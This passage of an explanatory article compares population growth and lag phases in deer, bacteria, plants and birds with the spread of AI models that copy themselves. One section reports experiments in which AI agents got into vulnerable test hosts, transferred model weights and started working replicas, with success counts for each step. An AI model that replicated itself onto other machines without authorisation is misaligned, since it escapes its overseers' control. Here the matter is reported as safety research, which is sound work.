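# AI copying and biological reproduction: generation time, compute limits and lag phases

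## Growth rate, generation time and lag phase, in organisms and in copied models

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights, which a computer can copy in minutes. Animals and plants reproduce more slowly. A deer has to grow up, feed itself and find a mate first, and many trees take decades to set seed. Invasion biologists, who study species that arrive somewhere new, have found that these species often stay rare for a long time before they spread. *The impacts of biological invasions*, a December 2025 review, cites an analysis of 197 non-native plants in which this lag phase lasted from 3 to 140 years.

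Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents (models joined to software that lets them run commands) can copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. If they can, the copies form a population, and biologists' questions about growth apply to it, including how long a generation lasts. An animal's generation time is roughly the time a newborn takes to become a parent. A model file does not mature, so whether a population of copied models has a generation time depends on what counts as offspring.

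### How fast a population grows

A population grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every unit of time. If N₀ is the starting number and r the growth rate, the number after time t is N(t) = N₀e^(rt). The population has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r. A herd with r = 0.2 per year doubles about every three and a half years.

The growth rate combines how many offspring an individual leaves with how soon it leaves them, which biologists measure separately. R, the reproductive number, is the average number of offspring over a lifetime, counting individuals that die early (for animals with two sexes, daughters per newborn female). T is the generation time. *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis* lists three common measures of it: the time in which the population grows by a factor of R, the mean age at which the members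 of one cohort produce offspring, and the mean age of the parents of all offspring born into a population whose age structure has stabilized. *A General Formula for the Generation Time* (2013) uses the third, which is the easiest to apply to machines because it requires only two dates for each birth, the start of the parent and the start of the offspring.

If every offspring arrives exactly T after its parent, the population multiplies by R in each interval T, so e^(rT) = R and r = ln R / T. With R = 3 and T = 5 years, r is 1.10 / 5 = 0.22 per year, and the population doubles in a little over three years.

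In real populations the intervals vary, and the formula becomes an approximation. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that a population with varied intervals grows faster than the formula predicts from the same R and T. Offspring produced early also reproduce early, which more than makes up for those produced late. The error can be small. For the 1918 influenza pandemic, they used a growth rate of 0.20 per day from American cities (a doubling time of 3.5 days) and a mean interval of 2.85 days between one case and the next from a study of Japanese households. The simple formula then gives R = 1.77, and the full spread of observed intervals gives 1.73.

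The growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of R and inversely proportional to T. In the example with R = 3, halving the generation time doubles the growth rate, while doubling the number of offspring raises it only by a factor of 1.6. This is why the speed of copying seems to matter so much for AI. Cutting T from years to hours has a larger effect than any plausible difference in the number of offspring.

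No population grows exponentially for long, because food, nesting sites or (for software) machines able to run it become scarce. The simplest description of this slowdown is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At half the carrying capacity, each individual contributes half as much growth as at the start, and at K growth stops, which produces an S-shaped curve. Real populations do not always level off at K. Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, note that introduced ungulates (hoofed mammals) usually overshoot their carrying capacity and then crash.

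### Three meanings of lag

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, defines the lag phase in its glossary as the time between a species' arrival and the onset of "rapid, or exponential, increase". The word "exponential" is a problem because a population can grow exponentially from its first day and still look stagnant for years. While the population is small, growing by a fixed proportion adds few individuals.

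A population of ten animals that doubles every three years reaches about 100 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty. An observer would see 90 animals added in the first decade and 900 in the second, and might well conclude that something had sped up the growth, although the per-capita growth rate, r, never changed. Crooks and Soulé called this apparent slow start the inherent lag in a 1999 book chapter that much of the later literature follows. Kelly and colleagues place the end of the lag at the inflection point of the growth curve. A logistic curve has an inflection point but a pure exponential does not, so in practice the end depends on the population size at which people begin to notice. The time to reach that size is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Growth from 10 to 1,000 takes 6.6 doublings, which is twenty years for these animals and less than seven hours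 for anything that doubles every hour.

A prolonged lag is a slow period longer than exponential growth at the expected rate would produce. If the ten animals were still ten after fifteen years and only then began to double every three years, exponential growth alone would not explain the delay. Identifying such a lag requires comparing the counts with expected growth, which Kelly and colleagues estimated from the number of founders, the age at maturity, the number of young per year and the maximum age in the wild. Their definition also requires a marked acceleration after the slow period, since some populations grow slowly throughout. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, adds that such lags can end when the invader or its environment changes, so a long period of slow growth does not reliably predict later growth.

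Detection lag is the delay between a population's arrival or growth and its discovery, and it can distort a recorded lag in either direction. When nobody notices the arrival, the record begins too late and the lag looks shorter than it was. Hawks, in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, quotes Crooks and Soulé on the Mediterranean fruit fly, which may have lived in California for more than 50 years before its discovery in 1975. When people are slow to record the spread, the lag looks longer. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* notes that dates taken from herbarium specimens often overstate how long a plant took to establish itself in the wild.

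The kinds of lag can also overlap. *From trickle to flood*, a paper on California's fruit flies, attributes their persistence in very low, undetected numbers partly to delayed growth, so the same years may count as both a prolonged lag and a detection lag. Separating the two requires independent evidence of how many individuals were present before anyone looked.

### Arrival, establishment and spread

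A delay can arise at any stage of an invasion. The first stage is arrival, when some individuals reach the new place. Establishment follows if they form a self-sustaining population there, and spread follows if that population grows and occupies new ground. The US National Academies use the terms of the growth equations to describe how a population goes from persisting to invading: R is above 1, chance losses no longer threaten the population with extinction, and its doubling time shortens.

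Many introductions never get that far. A handful of animals can die out through bad luck alone, and some species have a further handicap when they are few. An Allee effect is lower growth per individual in a small population. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* lists several causes, among them failure to find a mate, poorer foraging, and predators that a larger group would have avoided or satiated. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* distinguishes a weak form, in which a small population grows slowly but still grows, from a strong form with a threshold below which it shrinks. A common way to write the strong form is to add a factor to the logistic equation:

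dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

Here A is the threshold. With A = 20, a herd of 15 declines even on rich pasture, while a herd of 25 grows. A weak Allee effect can therefore prolong a lag, and a strong one can end the invasion. Allee effects can also slow the spread of an established species. *The spread of non‐native species* explains that densities are low at the advancing edge, so the pioneers there may fail.

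The number of individuals introduced and the number of separate introductions therefore both matter, and ecologists call the two together propagule pressure. If each introduction independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, twenty of them give an 88% chance that at least one will. *Seasonal reproduction leads to population collapse and an Allee effect* notes that the chance of establishment generally rises with the number of individuals introduced, and that an Allee effect changes the shape of this relation. In the example with a threshold of 20, a single release of 100 animals starts above the threshold, but if the same 100 are released in twenty scattered groups of five, every group starts below it.

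### What making a replica involves

A stored weight file does nothing until a machine runs it. Running a model to produce output is called inference, one running copy is an instance, and a machine or group of machines able to run one is a host. A replica is an instance that an earlier instance has set up on another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tracks agents through the whole process of replication on deliberately vulnerable test machines, and its milestones show how much work is needed besides copying the weights.

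The agent first needs a host it can get into. For a large language model, the host must have disk space for the file and graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the hosts and told the agent where to find them. They think finding suitable machines on the open internet would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

The agent must then transfer the model's weights. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), take up about 119 gigabytes, which a connection running at a full gigabit per second would transfer in 16 minutes. The claim that a model can be "copied in minutes" refers only to this transfer time. The agent must still install the inference software, the harness that lets the model run commands, and the prompt containing its instructions. It then loads the weights,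 starts the server and checks that the new instance answers. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the new instance answered.

A good many runs stopped between the transfer and the answer. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, got its weights onto the new machine in 27 of the 48 runs in which it accepted the task, and a replica answered in 16. Claude Opus 4.5 could not copy its own weights, which its developer Anthropic does not release, so the researchers had it install those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. It moved them in 32 of 37 runs and started the server in 26, but a working model answered in only 6. Four out of five of its transfers, in other words, left a very large file on a disk and no new member of any population. (Strictly, the successes were not offspring of Opus either, since another model was running. They measure skill at the steps.)

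The difference between a copy and an offspring also appears in an older scheme for a self-reproducing machine by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Hintze (2026) recalls in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The machine uses its own description twice, interpreting it to build the offspring and copying it into the offspring. Copying a weight file does only the second. Hintze argues that relying on the new host for processors and electricity does not disqualify the whole process as reproduction, since every organism depends on its surroundings and a virus uses its host cell's entire machinery.

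An offspring must also be able to reproduce. Hintze measures fitness as the mean number of viable offspring, but in one experiment he dropped the viability condition. He built very small language models, each of which produces the program that trains its successor, and in one population he let the fastest replicators become parents whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. Air and colleagues' criterion for an answering replica does not require it to reproduce, so they tested separately whether replicas could set up further ones, and found that some could.

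A population of copied models has a generation time if instances set up other instances. It is the time from the start of an instance to the start of a replica it has made, including the search for a host, the transfer, installation, loading, any failed attempts and anything else the instance does in between. Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes in the laboratory, with hosts supplied. If a company starts ten thousand instances from one file in its own data centre, that population has no generations, because no instance is the parent of another. Its nearest biological counterpart is the introduction of a very large number of organisms into a new habitat.

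When the formula r = ln R / T is applied to such a population, R must include the original instance as well as its replicas, because an instance can keep running after it makes a replica. A dividing bacterium similarly leaves two cells where there was one. With one replica per generation, R is 2 and the doubling time equals the generation time. If each instance makes one attempt per generation and only one attempt in three succeeds, R falls to 1.33 and doubling takes 2.4 generation times. Both figures assume that hosts are plentiful and that no instances are shut down.

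A model can also reproduce without copying its file. Hintze tried a slower method, in which a parent model trains a new one on text the parent has written. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights), which is very small by current standards, this took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU. The child recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. The training period would give such a lineage something like a childhood. Copied weights arrive complete, so the delays come from the host and the set-up.

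Comparing organisms with copied models means answering three questions. The first is how fast the population doubles. The second is what sets that pace, which could be the time an individual needs to mature or to set up a copy, the share of attempts that fail, or the supply of places to live. The third is whether there is a lag and, if so, whether it is inherent, prolonged or a lag in detection.

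## Deer, goats and other introduced ungulates

A herd of 29 reindeer introduced to St Matthew Island in Alaska grew to 6,000 in 19 years. Kelly and colleagues compared the herd with 35 other introductions of hoofed mammals and put its doubling time at 2.47 years. They calculated that reindeer with no shortage of food or space would double in number every 2.40 years. Better pasture could hardly have sped up the herd's growth, since it was already about as fast as reindeer biology allows.

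### Why a deer cannot breed faster

A young deer needs much of its food just to stay alive. What remains goes into growth, and only when the animal is nearly full-sized does it have enough to spare for pregnancy and milk. Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Body Size and Temperature on Population Growth*, set out a similar budget for a whole population:

power used = N × B + N × C/S + C × dN/dt

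N is the number of animals, B the power one animal needs to maintain itself, C the energy needed to produce a new animal, and S the average lifespan. The first term is the power used to keep the animals alive, the second is the power used to replace those that die, and the third is the power used to add to their number. If the food supply covers only the first two, the population has reached its carrying capacity and r is zero.

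Large animals reproduce more slowly because the energy needed to build an offspring rises faster with body mass than the rate at which the parent uses energy. This rate, the metabolic rate, rises with mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses energy about 8 times as fast. The energy needed to build a new animal rises in direct proportion to mass, so the heavier animal needs 16 times as much and takes about twice as long to produce each offspring. Generation time therefore rises with mass to the power 1/4. The maximum growth rate is r = ln R / T, where R is the factor by which the population multiplies each generation and T is the generation time. Because ln R varies little compared with T, r falls with mass to the power −1/4.

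The full relation includes temperature as well, because the chemical reactions of metabolism run faster in a warmer body:

r_max ∝ M^(−1/4) e^(−E/kθ)

Here r_max is the growth rate when resources are unlimited, M is body mass, θ is body temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy (the energy barrier) of the reactions that limit metabolism. With E at 0.6 electronvolts, a cold-blooded population that warms from 10 to 20 °C should grow about 2.3 times as fast. A warm climate doesn't speed up deer population growth in this way, because mammals keep their bodies at roughly 35 to 40 °C wherever they live. The theory therefore predicts that growth rates among ungulates differ mainly because of body size. It also predicts that a species 16 times as heavy has one-eighth the carrying capacity on the same food supply.

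Savage and colleagues found support for these exponents in data from algae to mammals, but later results have been less consistent. Pardo and Dulvy (2022), in *Body mass, temperature, and depth shape the maximum intrinsic rate*, estimated a mass exponent of about −0.3 for 63 species of sharks, rays and chimaeras. This is compatible with −1/4, but mass alone accounted for only 17% of the variation in growth rate. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, compared how fast individual organisms gained mass. Among animals and single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) that feed on other organisms, the rate fell only with about the −0.2 power of size. Among bacteria, it rose with size. Body growth and population growth can differ in animals, so these results do not directly refute the population rule. They count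 against the proposed explanation, however, because a physical limit on energy supply should also affect body growth.

The cause is also disputed. Glazier (2023), in *The Relevance of Time in Biological Scaling*, argues that the risk of death may set the pace of life, because small animals are unlikely to live long and so have to breed early. A correlation between metabolism and breeding speed fits both this explanation and the energy one. For mammals, the choice between them makes little practical difference, because Glazier's own figures for their generation times give exponents close to 1/4.

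### Maximum growth in one generation

If r_max is proportional to M^(−1/4) and generation time to M^(1/4), body mass cancels when the two are multiplied, so their product is constant. Niel and Lebreton proposed this rule for birds, and the constant turned out to be close to 1. Dillingham, Moore and colleagues extended the rule to mammals and sharks in *Improved estimation of intrinsic growth rmax for long-lived species*. Hatch, Haas and colleagues (2019) used 14 published population models to confirm it for turtles in *Life‐history constraints on maximum population growth for loggerhead turtles*.

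An ungulate with a generation time of 4 years has a maximum growth rate (r_max) of about 1/4 = 0.25 per year, so its population takes at least 0.693 / 0.25 = 2.8 years to double. For loggerhead turtles, which mature very late, Hatch and colleagues estimated an average r_max of 0.024 per year, which gives a doubling time of about 29 years.

The generation time in this rule is the one the population would have under good conditions. Niel and Lebreton calculate it as

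T = α + s/(λ − s)

where α is the age at which females first breed, s the yearly survival of adults, and λ the factor by which the population grows in a year. Combined with r_max × T = 1, the formula shows how much maturity matters. If females first breed at two and 90% of adults survive each year, T comes out at 4.6 years and the doubling time at 3.2. If they first breed at three, T is 6.3 years and doubling takes 4.4. A single extra year of growing up slows the whole population by more than a third. Hone, Duncan and Forsyth, in *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, found the link close enough in 64 species that they propose using the age at first breeding to estimate maximum growth when nobody can measure it in the field.

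A product of 1 also means that a population growing at its maximum rate multiplies by e, about 2.7, in each generation. If every instance of an AI model makes one replica, the number of instances only doubles. An ungulate population at its maximum rate therefore grows more per generation, but it grows more slowly over time because its generations last years instead of an hour or so.

### How often introduced herds reach the maximum

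Kelly and colleagues searched the literature for introductions with a known number of founders and at least one later count. They found 36 populations of 25 species, all isolated from other introduced herds so that immigration could not inflate the counts. For each population, they built an exponential model from the species' life history, using data from its native range in the 21 cases where they had none from the introduced herd. They then compared the modelled growth with the observed growth from founding to the largest recorded count, and classed a population as having a prolonged lag if the modelled growth was above the 95% confidence interval for the observed growth.

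Modelled doubling times ranged from 1.46 to 2.98 years, and observed ones from 1.96 to 24.91 years. Seventeen populations (47%) met the test for a prolonged lag. Some populations of a species could meet it while others did not. Two of the sika deer herds began with 54 animals each. The one in Japan reached 592 in 12 years, close to the model's prediction, while the one in Poland had 121 after 29 years.

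To find out why some herds lagged, the researchers looked at the length of pregnancy, rainfall and its variation, temperature, the length of the dry season, and whether the herd lived on an island or in the tropics. They also recorded whether native predators or competitors were present and whether people hunted the animals. None of these variables significantly explained which herds lagged or by how much, although the researchers had expected lags to go with long pregnancies, competitors and long dry seasons. They concluded that the lags are idiosyncratic, as others had found for birds and plants.

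That conclusion may be right, but 17 lagging populations are very few for separating the effects of so many variables. For example, the gap between observed and modelled doubling time was 4.5 years larger in herds that shared their range with a native competitor, with a 95% interval from 0.8 years smaller to 12.6 years larger. Competition could therefore have no effect on the lag or a very large one. The study also recorded hunting only as present or absent, although people had introduced 28 of the populations for sport, and heavy shooting of adults can keep a herd small for decades.

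A more basic problem with the lags is that, for 28 of the 36 populations, the study had only the number of founders and one later count. These give an average growth rate but don't show when growth was slow. Suppose ten deer double every three years until they reach a ceiling of 1,000, which takes about 20 years. If the only later count comes in year 60, the calculated doubling time is nine years. The herd appears to have lagged, even though it grew at full speed until it reached the ceiling.

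The study's figures suggest that this happened at least some of the time. All 12 populations with records longer than 30 years counted as lagging, compared with only 5 of the other 24. Australia's chital, a spotted deer from South Asia, went from 4 animals to 44,000 in 130 years. At the modelled doubling time of 2.35 years, they would have reached 44,000 in about 32 years and exceeded 10¹⁷ by year 130. No real population could grow that large, so the comparison doesn't show whether the chital had a prolonged lag, with a century of slow growth at the start, or spent a century near the largest population their habitat could support.

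The models may also overestimate how fast populations of the largest animals grow. A camel weighs roughly twenty times as much as a roe deer, so under quarter-power scaling its populations should take about twice as long to double. The models give doubling times of 2.77 years for Australia's camels and 2.42 years for roe deer in Germany. Scaling rules are too loose to settle what the figure for camels should be, but if the models overestimate growth, part of the apparent lag comes from that overestimate. *Pitfalls and challenges of estimating population growth rate* warns against mixing growth rates from counts with those from life histories, as this comparison does, because the two rest on different assumptions.

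Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect crashes or changes in growth rate between the two counts. They note that the modelled and observed trajectories were largely similar in the eight cases with more than two counts, and that hunting, predation and crashes would all make growth look slower than modelled. Since these factors would make a lag more likely to appear, the more secure result is that 19 populations showed no significant lag. Few founders and a slow life history therefore do not by themselves produce a prolonged lag. For the other 17 populations, the evidence supports slow average growth, but a delayed start is only one possible reason.

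### Bacteria, and a lag inside the cell

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has no juvenile stage. A cell grows to about twice its size and divides, and both halves can do the same. In *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times*, Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010) measured doubling times of 17 to 18 minutes in a rich broth at 37 °C. In a minimal medium, where the cells have to make their own amino acids, doubling took 51 to 54 minutes. Even with ideal food, doubling time has a minimum, because a cell needs ribosomes to build its proteins and ribosomes can only work at a limited speed. Lynch and colleagues think natural selection has brought the fastest bacteria close to that limit.

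The twenty-minute doubling time for bacteria is a laboratory figure. Bacterial divisions are hard to time in soil or in a gut, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, estimated doubling times from mutations. They divided the number of mutations per generation in the laboratory by the number a lineage accumulates per year in nature. If a lineage accumulates one mutation a year and mutates once in a thousand generations, it goes through a thousand generations a year, or one about every nine hours.

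Bacteria reproduce quickly, but they do not start dividing at once when moved from an exhausted culture to a fresh one. This delay is also called a lag phase, and it begins with the changes that starvation causes in the cells. Gervais, Kscheschinski and colleagues (2026), in *E. coli prepares for starvation by dramatically remodeling its proteome*, observed single cells as they lost their carbon source. All of them stopped growing immediately, and almost all were still alive more than 30 hours later, but their protein content changed drastically in the first hours. Cells in that state do not have the right mix of proteins for rapid growth.

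Bacteria begin adapting to a new medium very quickly. *Microbial lag phase can be indicative of, or independent from, cellular stress* cites measurements in which more than a thousand genes had changed their activity within four minutes of transfer. In *Promoter activity dynamics in the lag phase of Escherichia coli*, Madar, Dekel and colleagues (2013) used cells that fluoresce when particular genes are active, and distinguished two stages. The cells first gain no mass, then grow but do not yet divide. In *Optimization and control in bacterial Lag phase*, Schultz and Kishony (2013) explain that early in the lag phase the cells make the enzymes for using the new carbon source before they build mass, which delays growth slightly but makes it faster afterwards.

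The length of the lag depends on the cells' past. According to *Network analysis of the transcriptional pattern of young and old cells*, cells that have starved for longer take longer to divide for the first time, but their growth rate after that depends on their current medium. Moving from rich to poor food also causes a lag, because the cells suddenly need enzymes for making amino acids. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* describes slow-growing *E. coli* that keep a larger reserve of these enzymes even when they do not need them, and have a much shorter lag when the amino acids run out.

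If the lag lasts for time L and growth then proceeds at its usual rate r, the population at any later time t is N₀e^(r(t − L)). With a doubling time of 20 minutes, a one-hour lag puts the culture three doublings behind. Until food runs short, it will have one-eighth of the cells it would have had without the lag, although r is the same.

Bacterial lag has little in common with the lag of an invading species beyond the name. It takes place inside each cell, so even a culture of a billion starved cells goes through it. It is therefore not an inherent lag, which a large enough starting population would avoid, and it doesn't result from failing to find mates or company. The cells end it by preparing themselves to grow. A herd in a prolonged lag, by contrast, may consist of healthy adults that breed every year but lose as many young as they raise. It may not grow until the climate changes, a new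 mutation arises or an enemy disappears, and any of these may take decades or never happen.

Setting up a copied model is like bacterial lag in that a new instance needs its equipment in place before it can do anything. Once *E. coli* has adjusted to a medium, its daughters inherit the right enzymes and divide without a further lag. But every model replica must be set up on its own host, which slows growth in each generation instead of delaying the start once.

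## Introduced plants and birds that stayed rare for decades

Most of the herds in the ungulate study had only two counts, but botanists have followed some introduced plants for centuries. Herbaria keep dried plants with the date and place of collection, so a series of specimens gives a rough history of a species' spread. The sycamore maple first appears in British records in 1613. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) reports that it then took 320 years to begin spreading quickly, the longest lag in the study's data.

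Published lag lengths range from two years to more than three centuries, partly because researchers choose different start and end points. Some measure the time from planting to the first escape into the wild. Others start at the first wild specimen and stop when specimens begin to accumulate faster. Either interval may include the lag inherent in steady exponential growth, so it is not necessarily a prolonged lag.

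### Estimates from planting lists, herbaria and bird counts

The longest average lags come from Kowarik's 1995 study of woody plants introduced to Europe, which Curtis Daehler describes in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*. Kowarik counted the years between a species' first appearance on a planting list and its first appearance as a wild plant in a flora (a catalogue of a region's plants) or in unpublished botanical records. The lag averaged 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. In a similar study of cultivated plants in Australia, which used herbarium specimens for the second date, the most common lag was 149 years.

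The range of 3 to 140 years cited in the review *The impacts of biological invasions* comes from Larkin's *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions* (2011). Larkin counted a species separately in each of three regions of the American Midwest. He had enough specimens for 257 of these cases and found a lag in 197 (77%), with a mean length of 47 years. The review reports the 197 cases as 197 plants.

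Larkin measured each species' lag from its first specimen. He kept a running total of the species' specimens by year, reasoning that the total would rise in a straight line while the plant stayed equally common and bend upwards when it started to spread. He divided each year's specimens by the number of all exotic specimens from that year, so that a busy year for collectors wouldn't look like spread.

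Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, argue that running totals make lags look too common. Each total contains all the earlier ones, so an error in one year carries over into every later year, and the usual tests then overstate the evidence for a bend. The curves that Larkin fitted also assume that collectors find the plant much more often as soon as the lag ends, although a plant that has only just begun to spread is still rare. Hyndman and colleagues modelled the yearly numbers instead:

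n_t ~ Poisson(N_t e^(f(t)))

Here n_t is the number of specimens of the species in year t, and N_t is the number for all alien plants. The model treats n_t as a random count with mean N_t e^(f(t)), so f(t) tracks the species' share of the collections. A lag is an initial period when f(t) stays constant before rising. If N_t reflects only how much people collected, then for a plant that grows exponentially from the first day, f(t) is a rising straight line with no lag. The three researchers reject the idea of an inherent lag altogether. With this model, the proportion of cases with a lag fell from 77% to 40% in Larkin's data, and from 95% to 28% in an earlier New Zealand dataset.

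However, the correction for collecting effort can hide real spread. Alien specimens also become more numerous because alien plants spread, so a plant that spreads at the average pace keeps a constant share of them and appears to be in a lag. The model can also miss spread that would be obvious on a map. Hyndman and colleagues analyzed 603 Australian specimens of the seaside plant *Cakile maritima* and found a lag during years when the collection sites showed it spreading rapidly across the continent.

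Robeck and colleagues applied the method to 5,711 cases, covering 3,505 species in nine regions. They found a lag in 35% of cases, averaging about 40 years. Of 1,292 species established in more than one region, 12% had a lag in all of them, 30% had a lag in none, and 58% had a lag in some but not others. For most of these species, then, location seems to matter more than any fixed trait.

Birds appear to have shorter lags than plants. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013), in *Exotic birds show lags in population growth*, fitted models with a slow and a fast phase to counts of 17 species introduced to Hawaii. They found lags in 15 species, lasting 8 to 39 years with a mean of 17. In the final version of their analysis, 14 species had lags of 10 to 38 years, and the birds were most abundant about eight years after the lag ended. Neither body size, breadth of habitat and diet, nor propagule pressure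 explained how long a species lagged.

The bird data come from volunteers' annual Christmas counts, which measure abundance more directly than dried plant specimens do. But many counts began late. *The Birds of the Hawaiian Islands* (Pyle and Pyle, 2017) uses five that ran consistently for at least 20 years, and only Honolulu's, begun in 1944, started before 1971. If a bird arrived decades before the first count, the measured lag covers only the last part of its period of slow growth.

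### The experimental plantings in Hawaii

The planting dates are much more certain in a trial that the botanist Harold Lyon began in 1919. He had hundreds of foreign species planted on 111 hectares of degraded forest and former sugar-cane fields in the Manoa Valley, near Honolulu, to find trees that could restore the watershed. He usually planted 6 to 30 of each species, and workers weeded around them only at the start. Lyon and his grounds manager searched the valley for seedlings and reported every year from 1921 to 1950 on which species were escaping. The plantings became an arboretum, whose staff continued to record escapes, and botanists surveyed the site systematically in 2006.

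Daehler used these records to trace the 23 planted species that later became pests. The 21 woody species took an average of 14 years from planting to the first recorded escape, with a range of 2 to 22 years. The two herbaceous species took four and six years. No species began to spread between 23 and 89 years after planting. Kowarik's averages for Europe, which measure roughly the same interval, are about ten times as long.

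Eleven of the 23 species escaped ten years or more after the latest age Daehler gives for first reproduction, which contradicts his conclusion that all the invaders began to spread within a few years of reaching maturity. *Ardisia elliptica*, which first reproduces at two or three years, had no recorded escape for 18 years. Sixteen of the 23 first escapes fall between 1937 and 1943, although the planting dates range from 1920 to 1935. Lyon may have searched more thoroughly in those years, or conditions in the valley may have changed. In either case, 14 years is a short lag by European standards but several generations for many of these plants.

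The plants in the trial also had a good start. They grew in recovering vegetation close to natural forest, in a climate where they could grow all year, and usually with several others of their species nearby. A tree in a city garden in northern Europe may have none of these advantages. The Hawaiian results therefore show how soon a plant can escape from a suitable place, but they don't rule out long lags elsewhere. They also include only species that had become pests by the time of the study, so they omit any that had yet to spread.

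### Why historical records lengthen the estimate

A planting list often dates an introduction fairly well, but a specimen shows only that the plant was growing wild by the time somebody collected it. In South Africa, the first herbarium specimen of the grass *Nassella trichotoma* dates from 1952, although farmers knew the plant before 1930. The first Australian specimen of *Cakile edentula* carries a note that the species had grown wild there for 20 years. Floras lengthen the estimated lag further because decades can pass between editions. If two editions appear 40 years apart, a plant that escapes just after the first may seem to have spent another 40 years in gardens.

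Changes in collecting can also make it look as if a plant went through a slow phase. Few people collected plants when many of today's invaders were becoming established, and Hyndman and colleagues note that some herbaria at times did not welcome weed specimens. Once a plant is known as a pest, botanists look for it, and the number of specimens rises even if the plant is spreading no faster.

Lags measured from the first wild specimen are biased in the other direction, toward being too short. Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin appeared to have a lag of only seven years, which Larkin considered improbable for a long-lived tree. Ni, whose 2022 study is covered in Botany One's *New Modelling Reveals Opportunities to Blunt Plant Invasions*, suspects some recent estimates are too short because they leave out early reports in the literature.

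The age of the records also limits the estimate, since a plant first collected in 1980 cannot yet have shown a 60-year lag. In Larkin's data, lags averaged 67 years for the earliest arrivals and 16 years for the latest. When he used only the first 50 years of data for each species, he found no significant relation between arrival date and lag length.

### Proposed causes

Most of the variation in lag length must have causes other than generation time. Trees and shrubs mature more slowly than herbs, and Larkin expected them to have longer lags, but the averages were 42 years for woody plants and 49 for herbaceous ones. Robeck and colleagues found no relation between a plant's lifespan and the length of its lag. Generation time does set a minimum lag, because a plant can't spread by seed before it makes any.

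Small numbers may explain some lags. A plant that needs pollen from another individual sets no seed when it stands alone, an Allee effect that self-fertilizing plants avoid. Robeck and colleagues found that annual self-fertilizing plants were less likely to have a lag, and that only 18% of the plants with lags of more than a century relied on self-fertilization. But small populations do not always grow more slowly per individual. Daehler describes an experiment in which Memmott and colleagues released an insect in groups of different sizes. The smaller groups took longer to reach a given size, but all of them grew exponentially, so the delay was only an inherent lag.

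Some plants depend on another species that has not yet arrived. Most figs need a particular kind of wasp to pollinate them. A fig tree in a new country can grow for decades without producing a seedling, then begin to spread when somebody accidentally introduces the wasp. This kind of lag can end abruptly, regardless of how many trees there are. Plants that need animals only to carry their seeds seem to have less trouble, perhaps because many kinds of bird will eat the same fruit. In Larkin's data, species dispersed by animals had shorter lags (41 years) than those dispersed by wind or water (51 years).

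A population can also adapt to its new environment. If a mutation or a cross between two lineages produces plants that survive better there, the growth rate rises as their descendants take over. Larkin mentions smooth cordgrass, which people planted in San Francisco Bay in the early 1970s and which was spreading aggressively two decades later. Both the original species and its hybrids now do great damage around the bay. Hybridization may have ended the lag, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show that it did.

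Another possibility is that the plants first arrived somewhere barely suitable and spread quickly once their seeds reached a better place. Robeck and colleagues tested this in 553 cases with at least 15 specimens each from the lag and the spread. In 81% of them, the average climate at the collection sites differed significantly between the two phases. On average, 44% of the later specimens came from climates outside the range of the earlier ones, and in most regions the later sites were cooler. The researchers used the same climate data for both phases so that global warming would not be mistaken for a move.

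Poor sampling could produce a similar difference, because the later phase had about 25 times as many specimens. To check this, Robeck and colleagues split the records of each of 1,849 cases without a lag into artificial early and late phases at random points in time. The climate differences between these phases were smaller than in the plants with lags, which suggests that sampling does not fully explain the result. But among the plants with lags, the difference was smaller for those with more early specimens, so gaps in the early records may still account for part of it.

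Repeated introductions can shorten a lag even if neither the plant nor its surroundings change. If each planting has a 1% chance of producing an escape each year, the average wait for the first escape is 100 years with one planting and between five and six years with 20 independent plantings. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* describes such waits with a hazard function, which gives the chance that an introduced species not yet established in the wild will become established in a given year. The theory predicts that lags become shorter and less variable as gardeners plant more, and dates of introduction and establishment support this. Infrequent planting may help to explain why Kowarik's lags were so long, if many of his species were rare in gardens for their first century.

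Sahara mustard reached the American Southwest in several introductions and spread with no detectable lag. *Multiple introductions and population structure* used 2,915 records to reconstruct its spread and found that its range grew nearly exponentially, doubling about every 3.7 years. This fits the idea that repeated introductions prevent lags, although one species is not enough evidence that they were the reason.

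Late detection can also produce an apparent lag. Even after somebody finds an insect, it may take years to enter the records. The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down* explains that specialists first have to identify it, publish the find and add it to a database. An introduced species may therefore seem to spread suddenly when it actually spread earlier and was recorded late.

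### Sleeper populations

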